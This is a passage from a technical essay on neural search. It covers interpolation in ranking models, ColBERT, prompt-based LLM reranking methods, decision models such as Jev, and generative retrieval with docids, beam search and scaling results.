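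When a ranking model interpolates, it estimates a real quantity, because every query has some degree of relevance to every document, whether or not an assessor has graded the pair. If the training data contain the query "can permanent residents get student loans", with the passage on eligible groups marked as relevant, a model might give the same passage a score of 0.7 for a new query about Ontario's student aid program (OSAP). That score may be too high or too low, which would put the passage in the wrong place on the list, but it cannot create a passage that does not exist.

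Zhai uses pairs of words to explain why a neural network can make such estimates. A simple statistical model needs many examples of two words together before it can estimate how likely one is to follow the other. A neural network represents words as vectors, and synonyms have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. If a word often follows "student" in the training data, the network can also assign a sensible probability to that word's synonym after "student". The same ability allows a ranking model to connect "new in Canada" with "permanent resident", which BM25 cannot do.

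Dense retrieval interpolates, then looks up existing documents. The query's vector almost certainly doesn't match any document's vector exactly, but the engine returns only the nearest documents, all of which were already in the corpus.

Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models*, found that the usual tests mostly measure interpolation, where a test query resembles at least one training query, rather than extrapolation, where it resembles none. Of the TREC 2019 queries, 51% had exactly the same intent as a training query, and another 28% were similar to one. One 2020 test query, "average wedding dress alteration cost", was nearly identical to the training query "average cost for wedding dress alterations".

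Zhan and colleagues then trained each method twice on 14,000 queries, once with those most similar to the test queries and once with dissimilar ones. They tested it both times on the 97 TREC queries from 2019 and 2020. The scores are nDCG@10:

| Method | Similar training queries | Dissimilar training queries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.485 | 0.490 | +1% |
| Dense retrieval | 0.617 | 0.529 | −14% |
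| Reranker | 0.679 | 0.645 | −5% |

BM25 learns almost nothing from training queries, so unfamiliar queries barely affect it. Dense retrieval performs much worse on unfamiliar queries but still beats BM25. The reranker's performance drops less, and with 200,000 training queries the drop shrinks to 1%. Zhan and colleagues credit its design, which compares the words of the query directly with those of the passage. These were small models built on BERT, an early Google language model, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the rerankers of 2026. The results still show that learned ranking needs interpolation, and that it can work fairly well even without close examples.

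Some researchers deny that neural networks interpolate at all. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a strict definition, under which a new point counts as interpolation only if it falls inside the convex hull of the known points. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In d dimensions, a new point drawn at random from a ball is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d known points, which is roughly 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. In the paper's test on a large photograph collection, 90% of new pictures fell inside the hull when the test used 10 of the numbers that a trained network computes for each picture, and 1% did when it used 30.

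Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that in a network's last hidden layer, just before its output, most new examples do lie inside the hull. He also found that closeness to the training examples predicts accuracy better than being inside the hull does. This dispute is about how to describe what a network computes. The objection to generative search does not depend on it, because Chiang's reader would get a nonexistent paper whether the model had interpolated or extrapolated.

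### Which uses of a model the objection reaches

The objection applies to a model that has to recall documents. A title, citation or web address that the model writes from memory may not match any real document, and the biomedical test shows that this still happens often. Constrained decoding can prevent this by restricting the model to valid identifiers, but the model may still choose the wrong document.

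The objection does not apply to a model that judges a text it has been given. A reranker returns the same documents it received, in another order. It may misread a passage, or give too much weight to one that merely resembles a good answer. But Chiang's closing question is not a problem for it, because it is reading the original.

This holds even for some rerankers that generate text. The model in the large search proposal writes out the candidates' numbers, and it could repeat a number or write one that belongs to no candidate. But the software already has the list of candidates, so it can reject such a number at once. The German workers, in contrast, could detect the false floor areas only by checking the original plan.

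Written answers fall in between. A model that summarizes retrieved pages has those pages in its input, as in Zhai's open-book exam, but it can word its answer freely and can still attribute to a page a claim that the page does not make. A generated passage used only as a query does not carry this risk, because the engine discards it after finding the nearest real documents.

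## The proposal to let language models judge documents they are shown

A model that receives documents as input, instead of recalling them, cannot return one that does not exist. In 2021 the Stanford researchers Omar Khattab, Christopher Potts and Matei Zaharia argued for this use of language models in *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search*, a reply to "Rethinking Search". They proposed keeping the index and the list of results, and using language models to match documents to queries.

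### The case for keeping the documents

The essay describes a user who asks a language model when Stanford University was founded and gets the answer 1891. The correct year is 1885, but 1891 is plausible because the university took its first students that year. The user doubts the answer and asks for its source. The model names the university's About page, but it could as easily have named Wikipedia or the satirical newspaper The Onion. The user has no more reason to trust the source than the answer, and has to find the page anyway.

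A list of web pages lets users see where information comes from and decide which sources to trust, which the Stanford researchers call provenance. Metzler and colleagues also want provenance, and hoped to provide it by teaching a model the identifiers of documents. The Stanford group doubts this can work, because language models blend what they learn from different pages instead of storing each page separately. Later evidence partly supports this doubt. In the 2026 test of biomedical citations, the best model gave a real paper with a working identifier about three times in four, but readers had to look up every citation to find the false ones.

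An index also solves the problems with updating and deleting information that Metzler and colleagues acknowledged. When Wikipedia's page on the US president changes after an election, the search engine runs the new text through its language model, which takes a few milliseconds, and replaces one entry in the index. By comparison, the researchers estimate that training GPT-3 probably cost more than $10 million and took months.

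The proposal allows for written answers. One of its examples is a query for a Hall of Fame baseball player who won the most valuable player award in a game with Red Flaherty as an umpire, which takes three Wikipedia pages to answer. A language model alone might produce only the name Sandy Koufax. The proposed system would write a sentence about Koufax's election, his award and Flaherty's role as umpire, with a link after each fact.

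### Matching word by word

A companion post from Stanford describes the methods this matching was meant to improve on. From 2019, the standard way to rank with BERT was the cross-encoder, which takes the query and one document as a single input and is trained to estimate relevance. It doubled BM25's MRR@10 on MS MARCO, but each pair takes billions of arithmetic operations, so it only works as a reranker. Dense retrieval needs much less computation, but it has to represent a whole passage with a single vector.

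ColBERT, the model that the Stanford group developed, stores one vector for every token of a document. It computes the score in this way:

score(q, d) = Σ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ), summed over the query tokens i

For each query token, ColBERT finds the most similar token in the document and adds up the similarity scores. Suppose the query is "osap new canada". In the passage on eligible groups, "osap" might match itself at 0.95, "new" might match "permanent" at 0.60, and "canada" might match "Canadian" at 0.90, for a total of 2.45. A passage on repaying OSAP loans has no good match for "new", so it might reach only 2.05. The document vectors do not depend on the query, so the engine computes them in advance. ColBERT can search every passage of English Wikipedia in about 70 milliseconds. On MS MARCO, it placed the marked passage among its first 1,000 results for nearly 97% of queries.

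The Stanford group argued for a better retriever, and its essay never proposes asking a chat model which document is best. But its reasons also apply to reranking, since a reranker works on stored documents too and every result keeps its source. Reranking also became easy to try once large chat models were available, because anyone could put a query and a few passages into a prompt and ask for a judgment.

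### Five kinds of prompt

The five main ways to get a ranking from a language model differ in how many documents go into one call, meaning one run of the model on one input, and in what the software takes from the output. The table assumes a reranker with 100 candidate documents.

| Method | Input of one call | Result | Calls | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query likelihood | One document, then the query | Probability of the query | 100 | None |
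| Pointwise | The query and one document | Probability of "yes", or of each grade | 100 | None |
| Pairwise | The query and two documents | The better of the two | 4,950 for all pairs | One label at most |
| Setwise | The query and a few documents | The best of the set | At most 70 for a top ten, with sets of four | One label at most |
| Listwise | The query and 20 documents | An order of labels | 9 | The whole order |

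### Scoring one document at a time

Query likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the query after reading the document, rests on an assumption about searchers, namely that people who want a certain document type the words it would suggest to them. The score is usually a sum of logarithms, because a product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to handle accurately:

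score(q, d) = log P(q | d) = Σ log P(qᵢ | d, q₁ … qᵢ₋₁)

For the query "osap eligibility", a model might give "osap" a probability of 0.02 after a page on Ontario student aid, and then give "eligibility" a probability of 0.10. The natural logarithms are −3.9 and −2.3, which add up to a score of −6.2. After a page on gardening, the model might give "osap" a probability of one in a million and then "eligibility" 0.05. The score is then −16.8, so the gardening page ranks lower.

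A searcher wants to know how likely a document is to be the right one given the query, which is the reverse probability, P(d | q). Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(d | q) = P(q | d) × P(d) / P(q)

P(q) is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If all documents are assumed equally likely before the query arrives, P(d) doesn't affect it either, and the engine can rank by P(q | d) alone. An engine with data on page popularity could use it to set P(d).

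Lesota, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021), in *A Modern Perspective on Query Likelihood with Deep Generative Retrieval Models*, compare neural query likelihood with the older version based on word counts. The older version builds a small language model from the words of each document and treats the words of a query as independent. The neural version uses one model, trained on how people write queries, with the document as context. Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it, so "canada" becomes more likely after "new in". Lesota and colleagues call this approach generative, but the model generates no text. It only computes the probabilities of the tokens in the user's query, which takes one call per document.

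They also suggest that a search engine use these probabilities when deciding how many results to pass on, because a model that spreads its probability over many possible next words is uncertain about the query.

Pointwise ranking is the method that asks a yes-or-no question about one document at a time. The model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the software converts the logits of "yes" and "no" into a probability:

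P(yes) = e^(logit of yes) / (e^(logit of yes) + e^(logit of no))

With logits of 2.0 and 0.5, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. It ignores all other tokens, although a chat model may put some of its probability on an opening such as "The". This can change the ranking of passages. Suppose one passage gets 0.30 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no", and another gets 0.40 for each. The second passage ranks higher on the probability of "yes" alone, but the first ranks higher under the formula, with 0.75 against 0.50. Dinzinger and colleagues use the probability of "yes" alone for ordinary chat models, while the trained rerankers in their comparison score "yes" against "no".

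A yes-or-no question has no room for a passage that answers half the query. In the graded variant, the prompt describes several levels of relevance, such as TREC's grades from 0 to 3, and the software reads off the probability of each. The score is the expected grade:

score(q, d) = Σ k × P(grade k), for k = 0 to 3

A passage with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30 for grades 0 to 3 scores 0.15 + 1.00 + 0.90, or 2.05. A passage with probabilities of 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 scores 1.40. The scores also separate passages that share the same most likely grade, which would otherwise tie.

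All these methods make the 100 calls independently, so the scores are useful only if the model applies the same standard in every call. If it gives 0.82 to a fairly good passage in one call and 0.78 to a better one in another, nothing in either call can correct the mistake.

### Comparing documents with each other

Pairwise ranking avoids this problem because both passages are in the same prompt. The model receives the query, passage A on eligible groups and passage B on loan repayment, and picks the one that fits the query better. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary language models do not fully understand pointwise and listwise prompts, and that choosing between two passages is much easier for them. They report that pairwise prompting made an open model with 20 billion parameters competitive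 with a method based on GPT-4, a model they estimate to be fifty times larger.

A hundred candidates form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. In the simplest design, the model compares every pair, each win earns a passage one point, and the total points determine the order. Models sometimes favour whichever passage comes first, so a careful design asks about each pair in both orders and gives each passage half a point if the answers disagree. That takes 9,900 calls for one search.

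Most of these comparisons are unnecessary for a page of ten results. The software can instead start at the bottom of the list, compare the last two passages, move the better one up, compare it with the next passage and so on. After 99 comparisons the best passage is at the top. A second pass of 98 comparisons puts the next best in second place, and ten passes take 945 comparisons. This works well if the judgments are consistent, but they may be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Comparing all pairs would give these three passages equal scores, but with the shortcut the winner depends on the order in which they are compared.

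The model does not need to write anything here either, since the software can compare the model's probabilities for the labels "A" and "B". Pandit and colleagues describe a variant called PRP-Graph, which turns these probabilities into scores so that a narrow win counts for less than a clear one.

Setwise ranking puts a few passages into the prompt and asks the model for the best one. A call with four passages rules out three, while a pairwise call rules out one. The software can find the best of 100 passages by running a knockout tournament of 34 calls. The first round takes 25 calls and leaves 25 passages. The second takes six calls and leaves seven passages, including one that advances without a call. The third takes two calls and leaves two passages, and a final call picks the winner.

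To find the second-best passage, the software removes the winner and repeats only the comparisons that included it, of which there are at most four. Each of the other eight places in the top ten also takes at most four calls, so the whole top ten takes at most 34 + 36 = 70 calls. The software may also use the probabilities of all four labels. If A gets 0.60, B 0.20, C 0.15 and D 0.05, a single call ranks all four passages.

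### Writing out an order

In listwise ranking, the model writes the ranking as text. The best-known example is RankGPT, from 2023. The prompt contains the query and a numbered list of passages, and the model answers with the passage numbers in order of relevance, much like the ranking task in the large search model.

A hundred passages did not fit in one prompt at the time, so RankGPT works through the list in overlapping windows. With a window of 20 passages and a step of 10, the first of nine calls orders places 81 to 100, the next orders 71 to 90, and the last orders 1 to 20. Starting at the bottom lets a good passage rise through the list. A passage that BM25 ranked 95th can move into the upper half of its window, enter the next window, and reach the top in the last call.

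In a small example, a model ranks eight passages, A to H, with a window of four and a step of two. Their true order, from best to worst, is G, B, H, D, A, E, C, F, and the model always orders a window correctly.

| Call | Places | The model receives | The model writes | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | A B C D E F G H |
| 1 | 5–8 | E F G H | G > H > E > F | A B C D G H E F |
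| 2 | 3–6 | C D G H | G > H > D > C | A B G H D C E F |
| 3 | 1–4 | A B G H | G > B > H > A | G B H A D C E F |

Passage G has risen from seventh place to first. But D, the fourth-best passage, is below A, because the two were never in the same window. One sweep is certain to get only as many of the top places right as there are passages shared by two neighbouring windows. That is two places in the example and ten in RankGPT's usual setting, which is just enough for nDCG@10.

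The model may also leave a number out of the order it writes, in which case the software can put the missing passage at the end of the window. Each number depends on the numbers before it, so an early mistake can affect the rest.

The RankGPT team also worried that GPT-4 might have seen the standard test collections during training, so that it could rank well from memory instead of by reading the passages. Pandit and colleagues note that the team therefore built a new test set, NovelEval, from information that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended.

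### Models trained to rerank

All of these prompts work with a model that has not been trained to rank. The older approach is to train the model on relevance judgments, which changes its parameters but often not the form of its output. For example, monoT5, from 2020, is a version of Google's T5 trained on MS MARCO, and it scores a passage by the probability of "true" against "false".

Although T5 was built to generate text, Lesota and colleagues classify monoT5 with BERT cross-encoders because it takes in a query and a document and returns a relevance score. They reserve the word "generative" for models that compute probabilities over every word the query might contain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Reranker models work the same way as monoT5. They are prompted to judge whether the document meets the query, and the score is the probability of "yes" against "no".

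Dinzinger and colleagues trained two such rerankers and published their training method. They used 100,000 MS MARCO queries, each with one relevant passage and 15 "hard negatives", which are passages that a retriever ranks highly but the editors did not mark as relevant. Eight came from a dense retriever and seven from BM25. Random passages would teach the model little, since almost any model can recognize them as irrelevant. The labels contain some noise, because an unmarked MS MARCO passage may well answer the query.

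Training then adjusts the model to reduce two losses, or measures of error. One is a ranking loss, which compares the score s⁺ of the relevant passage with the scores of the whole group:

loss = −log( e^(s⁺) / Σ e^(s) )

If the relevant passage scores 2.0 and two negatives score 1.0 and 0.0, the fraction is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. Raising the relevant passage's score or lowering the others reduces the loss. But adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, so a model trained only on this loss can order passages well and still produce meaningless probabilities. The recipe adds a yes-or-no loss for each passage, which penalises the model for giving a relevant passage a low probability of "yes" or an irrelevant one a high probability.

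Listwise rerankers need complete rankings to train on, which human assessors rarely produce, so researchers generate them with a larger model. Pandit and colleagues describe an open model based on Meta's LLaMA that was trained on GPT-3.5's rankings for 100,000 MS MARCO queries. RankZephyr, a later model with 7 billion parameters, closed most of the remaining gap to GPT-4. Like RankGPT, it writes out a ranking for each window of documents.

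Other rerankers write a step-by-step explanation before judging a passage. Some smaller models learn to do this from explanations written by larger ones, partly so that users can see why a document ranks where it does. The search results still come from the list of candidates, but the software can't use a score until the model has written its explanation.

### Decision models

In September 2026 a San Francisco company, TypeSafe AI, released Jev, which it calls the first "System One model", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Such systems, which researchers also call decision models, return a probability for each allowed answer to a question and write no text. TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, who had worked at OpenAI on the methods behind ChatGPT, argues in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that chat models are badly suited to automation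 because software has to interpret the text they write.

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* explains how a developer uses Jev. The developer sends a "state", which can be any text, together with one or more questions about it. There are three basic types of question:

- A Noul asks whether a statement is true and returns a number from 0 to 1.
- A Choice asks for one option from a list and returns a probability for each.
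- A Score rates the state against a rubric and returns a probability for each level.

Noul, Choice and Score match prompts that researchers already used for ranking. A Noul is the pointwise yes-or-no question, a Score is its graded variant, and a Choice among passages is a setwise prompt. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) used graded levels with several decision models and found that going from two levels to three made little difference to their rankings, though it helped FLAN-UL2, an older Google model.

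Almeida writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate, which is true in the sense that it can only return answers the developer has listed. It can still give a probability of 0.9 to a passage that doesn't answer the query. For reranking, the guarantee adds little, because monoT5 couldn't invent a document either. Almeida also compares Jev with models that write strings, but leaves out rerankers like monoT5, whose scores have come from probabilities for years.

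The main new features are the training and the way one call handles many questions. TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions and has not published it. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the goal is for answers with a stated probability of 80% to be correct about 80% of the time. Asking a chat model to write down its confidence does not achieve this. As *kev* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, points out, the model then just produces the characters "0.9", and the probability of those characters is not the probability that the answer is right.

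The post describes Kev, an open imitation of Jev that appeared within a week of it. Kev starts from one of Alibaba's Qwen language models and adds a small set of extra trained parameters. It works in four steps:

1. The software joins the state and all the questions into one sequence of tokens.
2. The model processes this sequence in a single pass. A mask, which controls which tokens can influence which others, lets each question draw on the state but not on the other questions.
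3. An added component compares each allowed answer with a special decision token at the end of the question and gives it a score.
4. The software converts the scores for each question into probabilities that add up to 1.

No step produces text. Jev's design is secret, so Kev is evidence of how such a model can work, not of how Jev works. Kev's developer, Jared Palmer, did not have TypeSafe's training method and trained Kev only to give the same kind of output.

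Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced another open family of models on 1 October. Cloudflare's *Changelog* lists Clef, with 27 billion parameters, and Clef-flash, with 9 billion. Both accept requests in Jev's format, so developers can switch from Jev by changing the address and the model name. By November, *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) was also testing decision models from Microsoft and Google.

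To rerank with such a model, the software submits the question "Does document 1 answer the query?" for each candidate and sorts the passages by the probability of "yes". Dinzinger and colleagues describe two ways to arrange the input. In isolated mode, the state holds the query and one passage, so 100 candidates take 100 calls, as in any pointwise method. In joint mode, the state holds the query and all 100 passages, and the software submits 100 questions about it at once.

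Joint mode uses the same kind of input as a listwise prompt, but the model scores the passages side by side instead of writing an order. If two passages list the groups eligible for OSAP and one is out of date, the newer passage can lower the older one's score, because both are in the state. But the model's answer about one passage cannot affect its answer about another, so a mistake does not spread as a wrong number can in a written order.

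Joint mode needs a long input. One hundred MS MARCO passages come to about 13,000 tokens, and some of the BEIR collections need 40,000 or more. Cloudflare's hosted version of Clef-flash accepts only 24,000 tokens, which is enough for MS MARCO but not for those BEIR collections. Clef accepts 64,000 tokens but at most 64 questions per request, so 100 candidates take two requests, each containing all 100 passages.

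TypeSafe advises developers to split a complicated judgment into simple questions and combine the answers in code. A student aid site could ask whether a passage answers the query and, separately, whether it describes the current rules. It could then score the passage by adding 0.8 times the first probability to 0.2 times the second. If outdated pages still ranked too high, the site could change the weights without rewriting the questions.

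## Whether a model can name the right document from memory

A model that judges documents needs another program to find them first. Generative retrieval removes the need for that program. A model trained on a corpus receives a query and writes the docid of a relevant document (the number, string or code that identifies it), and software then opens that document. This is the narrowest form of the central idea of "Rethinking Search", and three of that proposal's four authors were on the Google team that built a working version within a year.

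### Training a model on its corpus

Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*, trained T5 models on two tasks, indexing and retrieval. If the page on OSAP eligibility has the docid 42915, the indexing task is to read the page's opening words and write 42915. The model does this for every document in the corpus. The retrieval task is to read a query, such as "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada", and write the same docid. Only documents with a known query can supply retrieval examples.

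Retrieval depends entirely on indexing, since a model can't use a docid such as 42915 until it has learned to connect it with some text. Training on both tasks together worked better than training on indexing first and queries afterwards, especially when a high proportion of the examples were for indexing. Tay and colleagues also tried the reverse task, writing a page's text from its docid, and tried replacing the text with a list of its distinct words. Neither worked as well as training the model to produce the docid from the page's ordinary text.

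The system is called differentiable because one training signal can adjust all of it. In a conventional search engine, training on bad results cannot correct the index, because separate software builds it beforehand.

The first tests, by Tay and colleagues, used questions from Natural Questions, a Google dataset, on collections of 10,000 to 320,000 documents. On the smallest collection, a generative model put the right document first for 33.9% of questions, compared with 12.4% for a dense retriever of similar size. On the largest, the lead shrank to about seven points, though it stayed above 15 points for a model with 11 billion parameters. The team left larger collections to later work.

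### What to call a document

| Docid | Example for the OSAP page | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One new token that stands for this page alone | Adds parameters for every document |
| Plain string | "42915", written as digits | The digits say nothing about the page |
| Semantic code | 4, 7, 1, 38, where similar pages share the first numbers | Two pages can end up with the same code |
| Text from the page | Its title, web address or a short snippet | Other pages may contain the same words |

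With atomic docids, the model computes one probability per document, so it ranks the whole corpus in a single step. This makes the model much larger. T5-Base, which many of these experiments use, has 220 million parameters but needs about 7 billion to name 8.8 million passages this way. Docids written as plain strings add no parameters. Tay and colleagues call the idea of memorizing arbitrary numbers digit by digit seemingly absurd, but it worked.

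The semantic codes come from clustering. The software turns each document into a vector and sorts the vectors into ten clusters, which gives every document its first digit. It splits any cluster with more than 100 documents into ten again to get the second digit, and repeats this until every cluster has 100 documents or fewer. It then numbers the documents within each cluster. If 320,000 documents split evenly, each digit the model writes rules out nine tenths of the remaining documents, and four digits narrow them to 32.

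Most recent systems use quantization, which replaces a vector with a few entries from fixed lists called codebooks. Residual quantization rounds a vector to the nearest entry in one codebook, then rounds the remainder using another codebook made for remainders, and so on. If a document's vector is (6.1, 2.8) and the nearest entry in the first codebook is number 12, at (6.0, 3.0), the remainder is (0.1, −0.2). If the nearest entry to that remainder in the second codebook is number 40, the docid begins 12, 40. The first number gives the rough position and later ones refine it. Product quantization instead cuts the vector into pieces, perhaps 16 pieces of 48 numbers each, and looks up each piece in its own codebook, so no single number in the code gives the overall position.

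Articles that cover several topics discouraged WeChat's engineers from using generated docids. *PDMR* (2026) proposes giving each such article several docids, one for each passage-level unit of meaning, so that any of them leads to the article.

### Searching one token at a time

When a docid has several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it:

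P(docid | q) = P(c₁ | q) × P(c₂ | q, c₁) × P(c₃ | q, c₁, c₂) × …

Working this out for every docid in a large corpus would take too long, so most systems use beam search. At each step, the software extends each partial docid it has kept by one token, then keeps only a fixed number of the most probable results. This number is called the beam width.

Constrained beam search also prevents the model from generating docids that do not exist. The software stores all valid docids in a prefix tree, which records the tokens that can follow each partial docid, and gives every other token a probability of zero. An operator can withdraw a page by deleting its docid from the tree, but whatever the model learned about the page stays in its parameters.

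Beam search has a weakness that no amount of constraint removes. It judges a beginning by the total probability of all the documents below it, while the searcher wants the best single document. In this example, the corpus has four documents with two-token docids:

| Docid | First token | Second token | Probability of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1, 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
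| 2, 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 2, 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

With a beam width of one, the software keeps 1 as the first token, because its probability is 0.6 and that of 2 is 0.4, and ends with a document at 0.30. It misses the best document, at 0.36, which begins with 2. A beam width of two would find that document, but real codes have far more than two possible first tokens. Octen's web model has up to 65,536 and keeps 20.

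Zeng, Luo and Zamani (2024), in *Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval*, explain why discarding a good option during generation does more harm in search than in ordinary writing. A model writing a sentence can usually use another word instead, but a document has only one docid, so if the model discards the beginning of that docid, it can no longer retrieve the document.

### From 100,000 passages to 8.8 million

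Until 2023, researchers had tested generative retrieval only on collections of around 100,000 documents. Pradeep, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Generative Retrieval Scale to Millions of Passages?*, trained T5 models on 100,000, then one million, then all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages.

The share of passages with a training query fell from 93% in the smallest collection to 6% in the full corpus. To fill the gap, Pradeep and colleagues used another model to write 40 questions, called synthetic queries, for every passage. For the OSAP passage, one might be "can permanent residents get osap". These queries turned out to matter most. On the full corpus, the original 2022 method scored at most 7.5 MRR@10, and training on synthetic queries alone beat every mixture that also included the passages' own text.

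The table gives MRR@10, with the best generative result for each collection:

| Method | 100,000 passages | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 65.3 | 41.3 | 18.4 |
| BM25 with synthetic queries added to the passages | 80.4 | 56.6 | 27.2 |
| Dense retrieval | 83.2 | 60.7 | 34.8 |
| Generative retrieval | 82.4 | 55.8 | 26.7 |

Every method scores lower on a larger corpus, because there are more passages to mistake for the one marked relevant, but the generative model's score drops more than its rivals' scores do. It reaches 99% of the dense retriever's score on the smallest collection and 77% on the largest. On the largest, BM25 with the same kind of synthetic queries scores slightly higher than the generative model, and it needs no neural network at search time. The generative model in that comparison had 2.8 billion parameters and took 14 days to train on 64 of Google's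 AI chips.

Larger models did not close the gap. With plain-string docids, scores rose from 13.3 at 220 million parameters to 26.7 at 2.8 billion, then fell to 24.3 at 11 billion. Pradeep and colleagues found this surprising, since a model that has to memorize a corpus should benefit from more capacity. They kept the training settings fixed, so the largest model may have needed different ones.

When the models failed, they usually named a real passage, but the wrong one. Even without constraints, fewer than 1 in 20 of the docids they considered were invalid, and adding constraints raised one score on the full corpus only from 11.8 to 12.0. References to nonexistent documents, the error that the interpolation objection predicts, therefore explain very little of the gap to dense retrieval.

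Generative retrieval still had an advantage on small collections. Among about 110,000 Wikipedia documents, the best generative model ranked the right one first for 70.7% of questions, compared with 56.0% for the dense retriever.

### Looking ahead before discarding

A year later Zeng and colleagues showed that pruning caused part of the loss at scale. Using RIPOR, then the strongest generative retriever, they compared beam search with an exhaustive search that scored every passage. Beam search did worse even with a beam width of 1,000, so it was discarding passages that the model would have scored well.

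Their system, PAG, gives every passage a second docid, a set of 64 words or word pieces that a trained model chooses from the passage. Because their order doesn't matter, one run of the model yields a weight for each word, and the software scores every passage by adding the weights of its words. During the beam search, each beginning then gets a bonus equal to the highest score among the passages whose original docids start with it. In the example with four documents, the best document under 1 has a probability of 0.30 and the best under 2 has 0.36. If the rough scores reflect this, the bonus favours 2, and even a narrow beam can keep the right beginning.

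PAG scored 38.5 MRR@10 on the full 8.8 million passages, compared with 33.3 for RIPOR, 38.2 for the best of seven dense retrievers and 18.5 for BM25. It answered queries 22 times faster than RIPOR, using a beam a tenth as wide. Its index took 3.3 gigabytes of memory, against 25.3 for dense retrieval. On the TREC queries it was about level with the best dense retrievers, at 70.5 nDCG@10 against 72.5 in 2019 and 70.0 against 68.7 in 2020.

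This overturned the 2023 result for MS MARCO, but looking ahead may not explain the whole improvement, because Zeng and colleagues also trained their model to imitate the scores of a stronger reranker, which was another change from the earlier models. PAG, the best-performing generative retriever in the comparison, also relies on a compact word index of the kind that the 2021 proposal was meant to replace. The word sets take up 2.8 of its 3.3 gigabytes, and for each query the software goes through the word set of every passage. Without the word scores, MRR@10 drops to 34.9.

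### What a perfect model would still get wrong

Either a poorly trained model or a poor search method can produce wrong documents, and experiments rarely separate the two causes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated them mathematically in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*. They assumed a perfect model, with the true relevance of every possible document, and asked what goes wrong when software restricts it to the documents in one corpus.

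The constraints can cause an error of their own. Suppose five possible documents are equally relevant to a query, with a probability of 0.2 each. Three of their docids begin with 1 and two with 2, so the model gives these beginnings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Now suppose the corpus contains only one of the three documents under 1, but both of those under 2. The right probabilities are then one third for 1 and two thirds for 2. The prefix tree allows both beginnings, because each leads to at least one real document, but it does not adjust their probabilities for the missing documents. The only real document under 1 therefore gets a probability of 0.6, while the two equally relevant documents under 2 get 0.2 each.

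Wu and colleagues measure this mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. If relevance is spread evenly, each token has k possible values and the corpus contains kʳ documents, the divergence at the first step is at least about

0.05 / kʳ⁻¹

With 256 values and 65,536 documents, so that r is 2, this is 0.0002, which is negligible. The error grows when relevance is concentrated in a few documents, as it usually is in search. In simulations, the divergence reached about 6 for highly concentrated relevance, compared with about 0.2 for evenly spread relevance. The error affects models that have to work on documents they were not trained on. A model trained on the corpus it searches avoids it by learning the right probabilities directly.

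Pruning causes a separate error, even without constraints. In one simulation, every first token leads to about 33 million documents. An irrelevant document adds at most 2.7 to its first token's total, and a relevant one adds about 5,400. Each total is around 39 million and varies by chance by about 3,800 in either direction, so one relevant document often fails to lift its token above the others. Wu and colleagues prove that when relevant documents are few and scattered, a beam with room for all the beginnings that lead to them still keeps only about half of those beginnings. The most probable beginning, however, almost certainly leads to a relevant document.

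Wu and colleagues checked this on MS MARCO with the codes from RIPOR, which have 256 possible first tokens. For each query, they treated the top 50 passages from a strong conventional retriever as the relevant ones. The 50 most probable first tokens included 67.5% of the first tokens that led to relevant passages on the development queries, 53.7% on the 2019 TREC queries and 63.3% on the 2020 TREC queries. The single most probable token led to a relevant passage for 90.5% of the development queries and for 70% to 76% of the TREC queries. These figures depend on one set of codes, and Wu and colleagues caution that nobody knows what a perfect model's probabilities would look like.

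The result suggests that generative retrieval works better for queries with one right answer than as the first stage of an ordinary search engine, where a reranker needs as many good candidates as possible. But looking ahead seems to fix much of this weakness. On the 2019 TREC queries, which have many relevant passages each, PAG's top ten contained 26.7% of them, compared with 26.6% for the best dense retriever.

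### Model size and the design of codes

Chatbots improved a great deal as developers made them larger, and *Exploring Training and Inference Scaling Laws in Generative Retrieval* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether generative retrieval does too. It compares two kinds of docid. In one system, the model writes ten-token snippets, and the software ranks documents by the snippets they contain. In the other, each document has a code of 32 new tokens. The models range from the smallest T5 to Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

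With snippets, larger models did better, following the curve

loss = (γ / P)^α + λ

Here the loss measures how poorly the model separates the right document's identifiers from those of random documents, P is the number of parameters, and the other symbols are constants that Cai and colleagues fitted to the data. For T5, α was 0.40, so doubling P divides the reducible part of the loss by 1.3. For LLaMA, α was 2.40, which would divide it by 5.3. But Cai and colleagues fitted three constants to only three sizes of LLaMA, so almost any results would have fitted well. The T5 curve is better evidence because it was fitted to five sizes.

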